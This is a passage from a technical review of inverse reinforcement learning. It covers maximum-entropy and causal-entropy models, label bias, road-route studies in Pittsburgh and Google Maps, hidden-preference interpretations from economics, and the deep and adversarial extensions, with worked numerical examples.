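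1. Give the destination a weight Z of 1 and every other state a weight of 0.
2. Work backwards. For each action a that leads from state s to state s′, set Z(s,a) = exp(reward of a) × Z(s′). Then set Z(s) to the sum of Z(s,a) over the actions available in s, keeping the destination at 1. Repeat until the weights settle, or for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Calculate the probability of each action in each state, P(a|s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s).
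4. Work forwards. Start with probability 1 at the origin and move it along the roads according to P(a|s), recording how often the model expects to take each action.
5. Multiply these expected counts by the features of each action and add them up. Adjust θ in the direction of observed minus expected features, and return to step 1.

After step 2, Z(s) is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s to the destination, with length limited by the number of rounds. In the Boltzmann-rational model, an action's probability depends on Q\*, which accounts for only the best way to continue. Here log Z(s,a) replaces Q\* and includes every way to continue.

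The algorithm printed in the 2008 paper gives every state an initial weight of 1, which lets a path end anywhere. Snoswell and colleagues found, and Ziebart confirmed to them, that the published algorithms compute the expected features only approximately. They wrote an exact version that also handles demonstrations of different lengths, and it learned rewards better in their experiments.

### Three equal paths

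Ziebart and colleagues used a small road network to show how their model differs from the 2007 one. Suppose that three paths with the same total reward lead from home to work. Path 3 leaves home on its own road, while paths 1 and 2 share another road from home until it forks.

If all the rewards are zero, each road has a factor of exp(0) = 1. Working backwards, work has a weight of 1, the fork has a weight of 2 because two paths lead on from it, and home has a weight of 2 + 1 = 3. The maximum-entropy driver therefore heads for the fork with probability 2/3 and chooses evenly there, so each path has a probability of 1/3. Under the action-based model (the paper's name for the Boltzmann-rational rule), the two roads out of home have the same Q\* because the best path along each is equally good, so each road gets 50 per cent. The fork's 50 per cent is then split evenly between paths 1 and 2,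 so the three paths get 25, 25 and 50 per cent.

The action-based probabilities are different on the way back, although the roads and rewards are the same. If all three paths reach work separately, the return trip starts with a three-way choice and each path has probability one third.

Researchers who use conditional random fields, statistical models for labelling sequences such as the words in a sentence, call this problem label bias. The action-based model divides probability separately at each junction, so a path through a region with many branches gets less probability than an equally good one through a region with few. The best path may not be the most probable. If path 3 were worse than the others by 0.5, the action-based model would still make it the most likely, at 38 per cent against 31 per cent for each of the others. The maximum-entropy model would give it 23 per cent and the others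 38 per cent each.

The two models also infer different rewards from the same behaviour. If a driver takes each path equally often, the maximum-entropy model infers equal rewards, while the action-based model (with β = 1) infers that path 3's reward is lower by ln 2, or about 0.69. If a driver takes path 3 half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the action-based model infers equal rewards, while the maximum-entropy model infers that path 3's reward is higher by ln 2.

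Ziebart and colleagues present label bias as a defect of the action-based model, and it is one if drivers compare whole routes before setting off. But a driver who decides at each junction, by looking at the best road onwards, would behave as the action-based model predicts, and the maximum-entropy model would infer the wrong rewards for that driver. The maximum-entropy model can also mislead because it counts every path separately. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass, the driver probably thinks of them as one route, but the model still gives them two thirds of the trips between them.

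### Performance equal to the expert's

Maximising the likelihood makes the model's feature averages equal the observed ones, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too. The model earns the same average reward as the demonstrations whatever the expert's true weights are, even if the fitted weights θ differ from them.

In practice, f̃ comes from a limited number of demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues note that the resulting error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a researcher can include many features without needing much more data. The guarantee of equal performance holds only if the expert's true reward involves no features beyond those listed. For example, matching a driver's motorway miles and turns does not ensure equal performance if the driver cares about the view.

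The guarantee also applies only to a learner who draws routes at random from the fitted distribution. In the two-route example, this learner and the driver both average 0.8 if A is worth 1 and B nothing, and 0.2 if the values are reversed. A learner who treats θ = 1.39 as the reward and plans the best route will always take A, averaging 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Planning with the inferred reward therefore does better than the driver if the trips by B were mistakes, and worse if the trips by A were. The guarantee does not cover a navigation app that recommends a single best route, because the app plans in this way.

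### Prediction without wants

The derivation used the observed feature averages, a list of features and the set of possible paths. It did not assume that the expert is rational or even has goals.

Maximising entropy can also be justified without psychology. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe a game in which a forecaster announces a probability for every possible outcome, and Nature then chooses the true distribution from a set that the forecaster knows. The forecaster is scored by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, so the loss is large when that probability is tiny. The forecast with the lowest worst-case expected loss is the maximum-entropy distribution in that set.

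When the set consists of all distributions with feature averages f̃, the proof is short. Under the maximum-entropy forecast, the loss on a path ζ is log Z(θ) − θ·f(ζ). Its expected value is log Z(θ) − θ·f̃ for every distribution in the set, so this is also the worst case. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss than this when the maximum-entropy distribution is the true one, because expected log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the truth.

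For example, suppose a driver takes the motorway on 60 per cent of trips and one of two back roads on the rest, and the forecaster knows only the 60 per cent figure. The maximum-entropy forecast is 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Its expected loss is 1.37 bits, using logarithms to base 2, however the driver divides the other trips between the back roads. A forecast of 60, 30 and 10 per cent would have an expected loss of 1.77 bits if the driver took the second back road on all the other trips.

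Grünwald and Dawid do not recommend this criterion, and warn that maximising entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. But the result shows what the method offers someone who only wants to predict. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended it to sequences of decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. They wrote that in their model "utilities should be interpreted as potentials", meaning quantities used to calculate the probabilities of decisions.

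The same method would work on leaves drifting through a network of streams. If leaves tend to follow fast water, fitting the model to their paths would give fast water a positive θ and might predict the next leaf's path well, even though leaves have no preferences. Mathematically, θ measures how quickly the highest possible entropy falls as the required feature average rises. In the two-route example, raising the required share of A slightly above 80 per cent lowers the maximum entropy by 1.39 per unit of share.

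Interpreting θ as what the expert wants adds a claim of rationality. For this interpretation to be correct, the expert must value paths by a weighted sum of the listed features, choose each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and have been choosing from the paths in the model. Ziebart and colleagues interpreted θ this way. They describe the agent as attempting to optimise a reward, and *Navigate Like a Cabbie* assumes that drivers "imperfectly minimize the cost of their route".

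*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* lists several reasons why behaviour can look random. The person may know something that the observer doesn't, the person's way of deciding may itself be random, or nature may add randomness to the outcomes of actions. The eight trips by A and two by B could have come from any of these drivers:

- A driver who values A more by 1.39 and chooses at random according to the model.
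- A driver who never makes a mistake, and takes B on the two days when the radio reports an accident on A.
- A driver for whom B is always better, but who usually takes A out of habit.

They could also have come from ten different drivers, eight who always prefer A and two who always prefer B. In every case θ is 1.39 and the predicted probability of A on the next trip is 80 per cent, but 1.39 correctly describes someone's preference only in the first case.

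The drivers may respond differently when conditions change. A toll on A might move the first driver to B on some days and have no effect on the driver with a habit. Rawat and Rust make a similar distinction in economics. Models that only summarise behaviour need no assumption of rationality, and they can predict the effects of a policy if it has varied enough in the past. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so economists who wanted to predict the effects of cutting it first had to estimate what car buyers want.

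### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The main test of the 2008 method used GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks. The drivers' experience ranged from one month to 40 years, with a median of nine years. The records covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Ziebart and colleagues matched them to a map with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between segments, and used the cabs' stops to split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips, which were too short (fewer than ten segments), too cyclic or too noisy. They trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

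Each path had 22 features: the miles driven on each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. All drivers and destinations shared one set of weights. To save computation, Ziebart and colleagues considered only a limited class of reasonably good paths for each trip.

The models predicted the route of each test trip from its start and end. The first measure is the average share of the distance that the predicted and actual routes had in common, and the second is the percentage of trips for which that share was at least 90 per cent.

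| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the actual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-based, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better than the others on every measure. In trips matched, it led the fastest route by nearly ten percentage points but the action-based model by less than three. Its lead over the action-based model was clearer in log probability. If the logarithms are natural, the actual path was typically about 2.9 times as probable under the maximum-entropy model.

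Because the model assigns a probability to every path, it can also predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, using Bayes' theorem. In the companion study, its predictions after 20 per cent of the trip were off by 5.8 km on average, compared with 7.3 km for the best version of Predestination, a system that assumes people take efficient routes. After 60 per cent of the trip, Predestination was slightly more accurate.

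These results show that a weighted sum of road features predicts experienced drivers' routes better than travel time does. They are weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted. Nobody knew the true rewards, so the tests could only compare the models with the drivers' behaviour, which could come from habit as easily as from preference.

The discarded trips could also matter. Dropping noisy GPS data is reasonable, but a cyclic trip may come from a cab cruising for passengers or a lost driver, and a model of someone heading efficiently for a known destination would do badly on such trips.

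Some of the remaining randomness in drivers' choices was a response to conditions the model had left out. In the companion study, Ziebart and colleagues predicted the driver's next turn when the destination was known. The model was right 91.0 per cent of the time without information about conditions, and 93.2 per cent of the time when it included the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports. On whole routes, the version with this information matched 82.6 per cent of the distance, and 61.0 per cent of trips at the 90 per cent level. That improvement over the first study has several possible causes, since the companion study also trained on 80 per cent of the trips and gave each road segment its own feature. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the remaining variability to influences the model did not observe.

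Another complication is that the model fits one set of weights to all 25 taxi drivers. In a survey for the companion study, 21 students who drove regularly chose among seven routes between two familiar places under six conditions, including rush hour, snow and night. No more than eight students chose the same route under any condition. If taxi drivers differ as much, the weights that best fit the group may not describe any one of them.

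### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to worldwide road data in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning. The road network had about 200 million states, and the training set had 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. As in Pittsburgh, the researchers removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long.

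Their algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, treats the driver as choosing randomly among all paths for the first H steps and following the single best path after that. It is the maximum-entropy model when H is infinite, the Boltzmann-rational model when H is 1, and maximum margin planning when H is 0. In tests on nine metropolitan areas, setting H to 10 gave the most accurate routes and made training 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many ways to cover the next stretch of road and approximate the rest of the trip.

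They measured accuracy as the percentage of car trips for which the predicted route exactly matched the driver's. A linear reward used a few thousand weights on road features. A second reward added a separate adjustable value for every road segment, 360 million parameters worldwide, and a third combined these values with a neural network.

| Behavioural model | Linear reward | Separate value for each segment | Neural network plus separate values |
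|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.44% | 48.53% | 46.82% |
| Boltzmann-rational (H = 1) | 45.24% | 49.00% | 49.88% |
| Maximum entropy (H infinite) | 45.21% | 49.22% | 50.07% |
| Receding horizon | 45.52% | 49.26% | 50.30% |

The fastest route matched 40.34 per cent of these trips, and adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.74 per cent. The three models that treat choices as random differ by less than half a percentage point in every column, while a richer reward function adds about four or five points to each. The receding-horizon model's 0.23-point lead over maximum entropy in the last column is only borderline significant (p = 0.051), even with 360,000 test trips. Label bias matters a lot in the three-path example but made almost no difference to accuracy here, so good predictions are poor evidence that a model describes people's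 mistakes correctly.

Worldwide, the final system matched 49.6 per cent of car trips exactly, compared with 42.8 per cent for the hand-tuned penalties. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that the system also improved routes for users in live experiments.

The maximum-entropy version was the hardest to train, because its loss sometimes jumped sharply when rewards came close to zero. This is a side effect of summing over every path. At a junction with one road to the destination and two loops that lead back, each with a reward of −0.5, each lap multiplies the weight of a path by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. But there are two loops to choose from, so each extra lap multiplies the combined weight of the paths by about 1.21. The combined weight keeps growing with the number of laps, so Z is infinite. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that Z can be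 infinite even when every reward is negative. Barnes and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens and showed that it cannot happen with a finite H.

The reward fitted to an individual road segment can reflect an error in the map rather than what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed, so the hand-tuned system sent drivers on a long detour along a narrow road. The fitted model corrected the error by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open to cars when plastic posts blocked it, and the model gave that segment a large negative reward. Both values improved the recommendations.

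Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect users' true preferences, because the demonstrations include poor routes despite their efforts to remove them. Another difficulty is that people using navigation have usually been shown a suggested route, and many presumably follow it. A driver who takes a road only because the app recommended it counts as evidence for that road just as much as a driver who prefers it.

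## Optimal for which objective: causal entropy, hidden preferences and local optimality (2010–2018)

Road networks suit the maximum-entropy model of 2008, because a driver who turns left at a junction ends up on the road to the left. Many other decisions have uncertain results. A doctor chooses a treatment but not the patient's response, and a helicopter pilot moves the controls but does not choose the next gust of wind. For such cases the 2008 paper offered an approximation, which multiplies the weight of each path by the probability that the environment produces it:

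P(ζ) ∝ exp(θ·f(ζ)) × the product of the transition probabilities along ζ

Ziebart and colleagues replaced this formula in 2010 with one that handles random outcomes correctly. The new version also makes clear a point that was hard to see in the 2008 derivation, which is that the maximum-entropy expert makes no mistakes. Its behaviour is exactly optimal for an objective that includes more than the reward.

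### Luck treated as choice

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fault in the old formula with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A traveller can reach a goal worth 1 by a detour, which always works, or try a shortcut, which reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a disaster worth −100. Suppose the detour has a penalty of 1 (in their version, discounting makes it less attractive instead). The detour is then worth 0, and the shortcut is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 on average.

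The formula gives the detour a weight of exp(0) = 1, the lucky shortcut a weight of 0.5 × exp(1), or about 1.36, and the unlucky shortcut a weight of 0.5 × exp(−100), which is practically zero. The model therefore predicts that the traveller takes the shortcut 58 per cent of the time and practically never meets disaster. Nobody can behave like this, because someone who takes the shortcut on 58 per cent of trips will meet disaster on 29 per cent.

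The cause is easier to see with the transition probability moved inside the exponential, where a factor of 0.5 becomes a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, on the path's reward. The formula treats the traveller as able to choose the lucky outcome by accepting that penalty. Making the disaster worse changes almost nothing, since the unlucky path already has almost no weight. An observer who uses the formula therefore can't explain caution as fear of the disaster. If a traveller takes the shortcut on fewer than a third of trips, the observer must conclude that the traveller enjoys the detour.

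Applying the maximum-entropy principle directly to whole paths has a related fault. Suppose one action leads at random to one of ten equally good streets. This adds log 10, or 2.3, to the entropy of the path, although the driver made only one choice. Maximising path entropy therefore favours that action. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, calls the extra 2.3 "bonus entropy" and warns that it can produce policies that simply steer towards unpredictable places.

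### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equations

The 2010 method maximises causal entropy instead. This is the randomness of the expert's actions, each conditioned only on what the expert knew when taking it:

H = E[−Σₜ γ^t log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the randomness of the environment's responses and the causal entropy. The expert controls only the causal entropy. Causal entropy conditions each action only on the past, an idea from information theory, where engineers had used it to study communication channels with feedback. Ordinary conditional entropy would condition each action on the entire sequence of states, including later ones. An observer who already knows that the traveller was later halfway along the detour has no uncertainty left about which road the traveller chose.

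Ziebart and colleagues looked for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature averages, while holding the environment's transition probabilities fixed. The derivation again uses Lagrange multipliers, which again become the reward weights. In Gleave and Toyer's notation, the solution is

Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q_soft(s,a))

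π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equations, which define Q\*, have the same form except that V(s) is the highest Q value available in s. The log-sum-exp in the second line is a "soft" maximum. For two actions worth 5 and 0 it gives 5.01, hardly more than the maximum. For two actions worth 5 each it gives 5.69, because a second good option raises the value.

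When each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, V_soft(s) is log Z(s), the logarithm of the summed path weights from the 2008 algorithm, and the two models agree. When outcomes are random, they differ in one step. The 2008 algorithm averages the weights of the possible next states and then takes the logarithm, while the soft Bellman equations average the logarithms. For the shortcut, the 2008 algorithm gives log(0.5e¹ + 0.5e⁻¹⁰⁰) = 0.31 and the soft Bellman equations give −49.5, so the causal-entropy traveller takes the shortcut about three times in 10²² trips.

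Fitting follows the backward–forward algorithm of 2008, with the soft Bellman equations in the backward part.

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. To produce imperfect demonstrations, they added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller and recorded five flights of 100 time steps. A controller learned by maximum margin planning performed poorly on the true cost, because no cost function has an optimal flight whose features match those of the noisy flights. The optimal controller for the cost learned with causal entropy did better than the demonstrations.

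With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost (one that grows with the square of each deviation), the learned controller can never do worse on average than the demonstrations. The fitted policy matches their performance, and the optimal controller is the same policy without its random variation. Removing that variation can't raise the expected cost. However, the demonstrations favoured the method because their noise was scattered around an optimum, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a pilot who always drifts the same way.

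### An expert who is exactly optimal

The soft Bellman equations above set β to 1. For any other β, the soft value becomes V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q_soft(s,a)), and the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β Q_soft(s,a)). This policy is the best possible one for the entropy-regularised objective:

expected discounted reward + (1/β) × causal entropy

To see why, take a single decision and let p(a) be the model's probabilities, exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)). For any policy π, substituting the definition of p gives

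Σ π(a)Q(a) + (1/β)H(π) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a)) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a))

The left side is the objective. The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The sum in the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and p, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore p, which achieves the value V_soft. In a longer problem, the same argument applies first to the last decision, then to the one before it with V_soft as the value of what follows, and so on back to the start.

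For the driver who takes route A eight times in ten, the fitted reward at β = 1 is 1.39 for A and 0 for B. Always taking A earns 1.39 and has no entropy, so it scores 1.39. Taking A 80 per cent of the time earns 1.11 on average, but the entropy of an 80–20 split is 0.50, so it scores 1.61. The driver would therefore do worse on this objective by always taking A.

Gleave and Toyer explain the entropy bonus as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which is how most people who use the model think of it. In the mathematics, though, the trips by B are part of the expert's objective. Rawat and Rust object that it isn't clear why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They mention one justification, from the economists Matejka and McKay, who in 2015 studied a person for whom it is costly to learn how good each option is. If entropy measures the cost of the information,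 the person's best strategy leads to choice probabilities of the same exponential form. That result covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences would mean modelling how the person's beliefs change as they learn.

### One path or ten

The maximum-entropy expert values having many ways to continue, because its objective includes entropy, whereas in the Boltzmann-rational model of 2007 only the best continuation counts. An observer can therefore draw opposite conclusions about the expert's preferences depending on which model they assume.

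Suppose that action a leads to a single path worth 1 and action b leads to ten paths worth 0.5 each. Every path under b is worse than the one under a. At β = 1, the two experts behave as follows:

| | Value of a | Value of b | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational expert | 1 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Maximum-entropy expert | 1 | 0.5 + log 10 = 2.80 | 86% |

An observer who watches the maximum-entropy expert but assumes the Boltzmann-rational model sees b chosen 86 per cent of the time and concludes that b is better than a by log(0.86/0.14), or about 1.8, when it is worse by 0.5. More demonstrations would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion. Conversely, an observer who watches the Boltzmann-rational expert but assumes the maximum-entropy model sees b chosen 38 per cent of the time and infers that each path under b is worse than a by 2.8.

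This variety lowers the maximum-entropy expert's average reward to 0.57, compared with 0.81 for the Boltzmann-rational expert and 1 for someone who always takes *a*. The effect shrinks as β grows, because entropy then counts for less. Above a β of about 4.6, the maximum-entropy expert also takes *a* more often than *b*.

An observer can't tell from the frequency of b alone which expert they are watching, but they could if the options changed. If each of the ten paths split into two equally good ones, the maximum-entropy expert would take b 92 per cent of the time, while the Boltzmann-rational expert would still take it 38 per cent of the time.

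### An expert with reasons the observer can't see

Economists had reached the same equations more than twenty years before Ziebart, starting from the opposite assumption about the expert. John Rust's 1987 work, which Rawat and Rust review, extended Daniel McFadden's work on single choices to sequences of decisions. It founded much of what economists call dynamic discrete choice, the study of people's preferences through such sequences.

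Rust faced the problem that strict optimality could not explain in the example of the two routes, where choices differ although the recorded state is the same. Rust assumed that the person knows something the record leaves out and makes no mistakes. The reward for action a is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a preference shock that the person sees and the observer doesn't. The shocks are drawn independently for each action at each step from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. The person sees all the shocks for the current step and always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a).

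This person never makes a mistake. But an observer who doesn't see the shocks can only work out how often each action will come out on top, and for Gumbel shocks of scale σ the answer is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

This is the maximum-entropy policy with β = 1/σ. The average value of the best action, before the person sees the shocks, is σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), which is V_soft. The two models therefore have the same soft Bellman equations.

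When the person takes action a, the average shock for that action is −σ log π(a|s). Averaged over all actions, this is σ times the entropy of the policy. The entropy bonus is therefore the unseen reward that people get by choosing whichever option suits them at the time.

For the driver with the two routes and σ = 1, the shock for A averages 0.22 on the days when the driver takes A, and the shock for B averages 1.61 on the days when the driver takes B. The driver therefore averages 1.39 + 0.22 = 1.61 on the A days and 0 + 1.61 = 1.61 on the B days. On the two days in ten when the driver took B, it was the better route, perhaps because the driver had a parcel to collect there. Someone who took A every day would average 1.39.

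If the trips by B were mistakes, a navigation app that tells the driver to take A every time raises the driver's average from 1.11 to 1.39. If the driver had good reasons for them, the app lowers the average from 1.61 to 1.39. The two drivers take B equally often and in the same random pattern, so the app's designers can't learn from more records of the same kind whether the app helps. They would need other evidence, such as the driver's own explanation or a record of what the driver knew on each trip.

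Some computer scientists have adopted the economists' interpretation. In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) modelled car journeys through Fortaleza, Brazil, using data from 272 roadside number-plate sensors. They argued that drivers' choices of road look random only because the observer can't see everything the drivers take into account. They also proved that maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of their model.

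The economists' version also makes demanding assumptions. The shocks must add to the reward, follow the Gumbel distribution and be independent from one step to the next. Rawat and Rust call the last two assumptions restrictive and say they are made to keep the computation manageable. In practice, hidden reasons often persist. If roadworks block A for three weeks, the driver takes B every day throughout, but a model with fresh shocks each day treats this as a series of coincidences or as evidence that the driver prefers B. Methods that allow for persistent shocks exist, but they are still slow.

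### Doctors and missing records

Hidden information matters most where researchers use records to judge experts. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment A is better for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. Every doctor prescribes correctly, but the database omits blood pressure. Conventional IRL applied to the database would suggest that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the decisions were poor. The true explanation fits the data equally well.

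Benac and colleagues assume the doctors' decisions were sound and estimate how much information would have to be missing from the data for that to be true. They first fit a maximum-causal-entropy model to the records. They then hold its reward function fixed and add separate adjustments to the reward for each trajectory (one patient's treatment, for example), limited to particular regions of the state space. A penalty keeps the adjustments as small as possible, and their total size is their measure of missing information.

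In simulations where the researchers knew what information the learner lacked, this measure was generally larger when more was missing. In one navigation task, the expert knew whether to turn left or right at a central point, but the learner saw only the expert's position. Around that point, conventional IRL predicted 67.9 per cent of actions correctly. The adjustments, whose average size was 1.2, raised this to 99.6 per cent. With two turns, the average size was 1.1 when both depended on the same hidden fact and 2.7 when they depended on separate facts. In a simulator of chemotherapy decisions, hiding more of the patient's condition raised the size from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65.

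They also used records of patients with low blood pressure in intensive care. Each hour, the clinicians chose between no treatment, a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, or both. With all 14 clinical variables and the time, conventional IRL matched 63 per cent of the clinicians' decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89 per cent. The adjustments had a size of 5.63 with all these inputs and 13.66 with only the time. Adding variables that carry little information about treatment barely changed the size.

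The intensive-care result doesn't show that the clinicians were right, because an adjustment can fit a clinician's mistake as easily as a response to something unrecorded at the bedside. Large enough adjustments could reproduce any sequence of decisions. The 5.63 is the amount of context that must be missing if the clinicians acted almost optimally. Someone who doubts that they did could treat it as a measure of their errors.

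### Global and local optimality

Both kinds of expert described so far, the one who values entropy and the one with hidden reasons, take every available path into account. The model represents this with Z, the sum of the weights of all paths, so the demonstration is very improbable if a much better path exists anywhere. To make the demonstration probable, the learner has to infer low rewards for the alternatives.

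Such inferences are sound if the expert considered the alternatives and rejected them. But a skilled driver may take every bend perfectly on a route that is far longer than necessary because they never thought of the shorter one. The driver's path is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it, but not globally optimal, because a very different path would be better. A learner that assumes global optimality infers that the driver dislikes something about the shorter route.

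When states and actions are continuous, as with a robot arm, the time needed to compute Z grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoids this by approximating Z using only the rewards of paths close to the demonstration, so it no longer compares the demonstration with distant paths.

Let u be the demonstrated sequence of actions and r(u) its total reward. For a nearby sequence ũ, they used a second-order Taylor expansion:

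r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + g·(ũ − u) + ½ (ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the total reward changes as the actions change, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the reward curves. With this approximation, Z becomes the integral of a bell curve, which has an exact formula. The log-likelihood of the demonstration is then

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

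where d is the number of action variables. Near a peak in the reward, H is negative definite (the reward curves downwards in every direction), so the first term is at most zero. It reaches zero when g is zero, which means that the demonstration sits exactly on a peak. The second term is larger for steeper peaks. The best reward function therefore puts the demonstration close to the top of a steep hill, and the height of other hills doesn't enter the formula.

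For example, suppose a driver keeps half a metre from the centre of the lane, and the reward for being x metres off-centre is −wx², with w unknown. At x = 0.5 the gradient is −w and the second derivative is −2w. The log-likelihood is −w/4 + ½ log 2w plus a constant, which is highest at w = 2. With that weight, the model's bell curve has a standard deviation of half a metre, so the driver's position counts as a typical slip. This is still the maximum-entropy model, with random scatter around an optimum, but the optimum only has to be local.

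To test the method, Levine and Koltun simulated an expert moving on a plane, where the reward had a peak in the centre and four pits around it. They produced some demonstrations by finding the globally best path and others by improving a random path until no small change helped. Then they measured how much true reward they lost by planning with the learned reward from 32 new starting points. With enough examples of either kind, their method recovered the correct behaviour. Maximum-entropy IRL did not recover it from locally optimal examples, however many it had, although some of its error came from dividing the plane into a grid.

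The method also worked on problems too large for the methods it was compared with. On a simulated robot arm, the maximum-entropy method became impractical beyond two joints, while the new method's running time rose only moderately as joints were added. In a driving simulator with continuous steering and braking, the new method learned three driving styles from human demonstrations lasting 13 seconds each. The learned aggressive style averaged 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 for the human driver. The learned tailgating style matched less closely, averaging 97.5 km/h against 115.3. The drivers' true rewards were unknown, so only the experiments on the plane and with the robot arm could test whether the method recovers a true reward. In those experiments, every locally optimal example was an exact local optimum of a known reward, which is the ideal case for the method.

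The drawback is that the method makes no use of global optimality when the expert has it, as Levine and Koltun acknowledge. In the two-route example, switching from A to B is a large change, so the eight-to-two split would give the learner almost no information about which route the driver prefers. The learner would have to infer that from how the driver steers along each route. The method also requires features that vary smoothly, a fixed number of steps and actions whose outcomes are certain.

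### Neural networks and the same expert

The 2008 method needed a researcher to list the features of the reward, and it needed an algorithm that could visit every state. From 2015, researchers used neural networks to remove both requirements. The networks could represent far more complicated rewards, but the new methods assumed the same link between reward and behaviour.

Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced Maximum Entropy Deep IRL in 2015, using a neural network as the reward function. According to Gleave and Toyer, it was one of the first extensions of maximum-entropy IRL and could learn rewards in grid worlds from pixel images. The fitting procedure is nearly the same, but the learner adjusts the network's parameters instead of a list of weights. The derivation from feature matching no longer applies to such a reward, so the justification is instead that the fitted reward makes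 the demonstrations probable under the assumed model.

*Guided Cost Learning* (2016) extended this to robot control, where nobody has an exact model of how the robot's actions affect its surroundings. Because summing over all paths is impossible, the method samples paths from a policy that it trains alongside the reward. It weights each path by exp(reward) divided by its sampling probability, which corrects for the difference between that policy and the maximum-entropy one. After each reward update, a few steps of reinforcement learning move the policy towards higher reward plus entropy.

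Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues published in 2018, trains two systems against each other. One is a policy π that tries to behave like the expert. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given action came from the expert rather than the policy:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Here f is a neural network. The policy's training reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Averaged over the policy's actions, this is the mean of f plus the policy's entropy, so the policy again maximises reward plus entropy with β = 1. If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert and f(s,a) equals log π_E(a|s), the logarithm of the expert's probability of each action.

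This f mixes the immediate reward with the value of what comes later, so Fu and colleagues split the network into two parts to separate them. They proved that one part recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if each action has a certain outcome and the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust describe a test on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with two of its legs disabled. A policy from an earlier adversarial method, which learns to imitate without a reusable reward, failed completely, but the reward from adversarial IRL let the robot learn to crawl.

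All these proofs assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, and demonstrations can't contradict that assumption if the reward is unrestricted. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s) fits any observed policy perfectly. Each state's action probabilities add up to 1, so V_soft is log 1 = 0 everywhere, and the soft Bellman equations return the same policy. For the driver, this reward is −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B, again a difference of 1.39. Any expert who gives every action some probability is therefore exactly optimal for some reward plus entropy, even a driver who takes the worse route eight times in ten out of habit. Restricting the reward, for example to a short list of road features, can make such a habit show up as a poor fit. A neural network that can assign any reward to any action will fit the habit as a preference.

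## Experts who make the same mistake every time (2015–2022)

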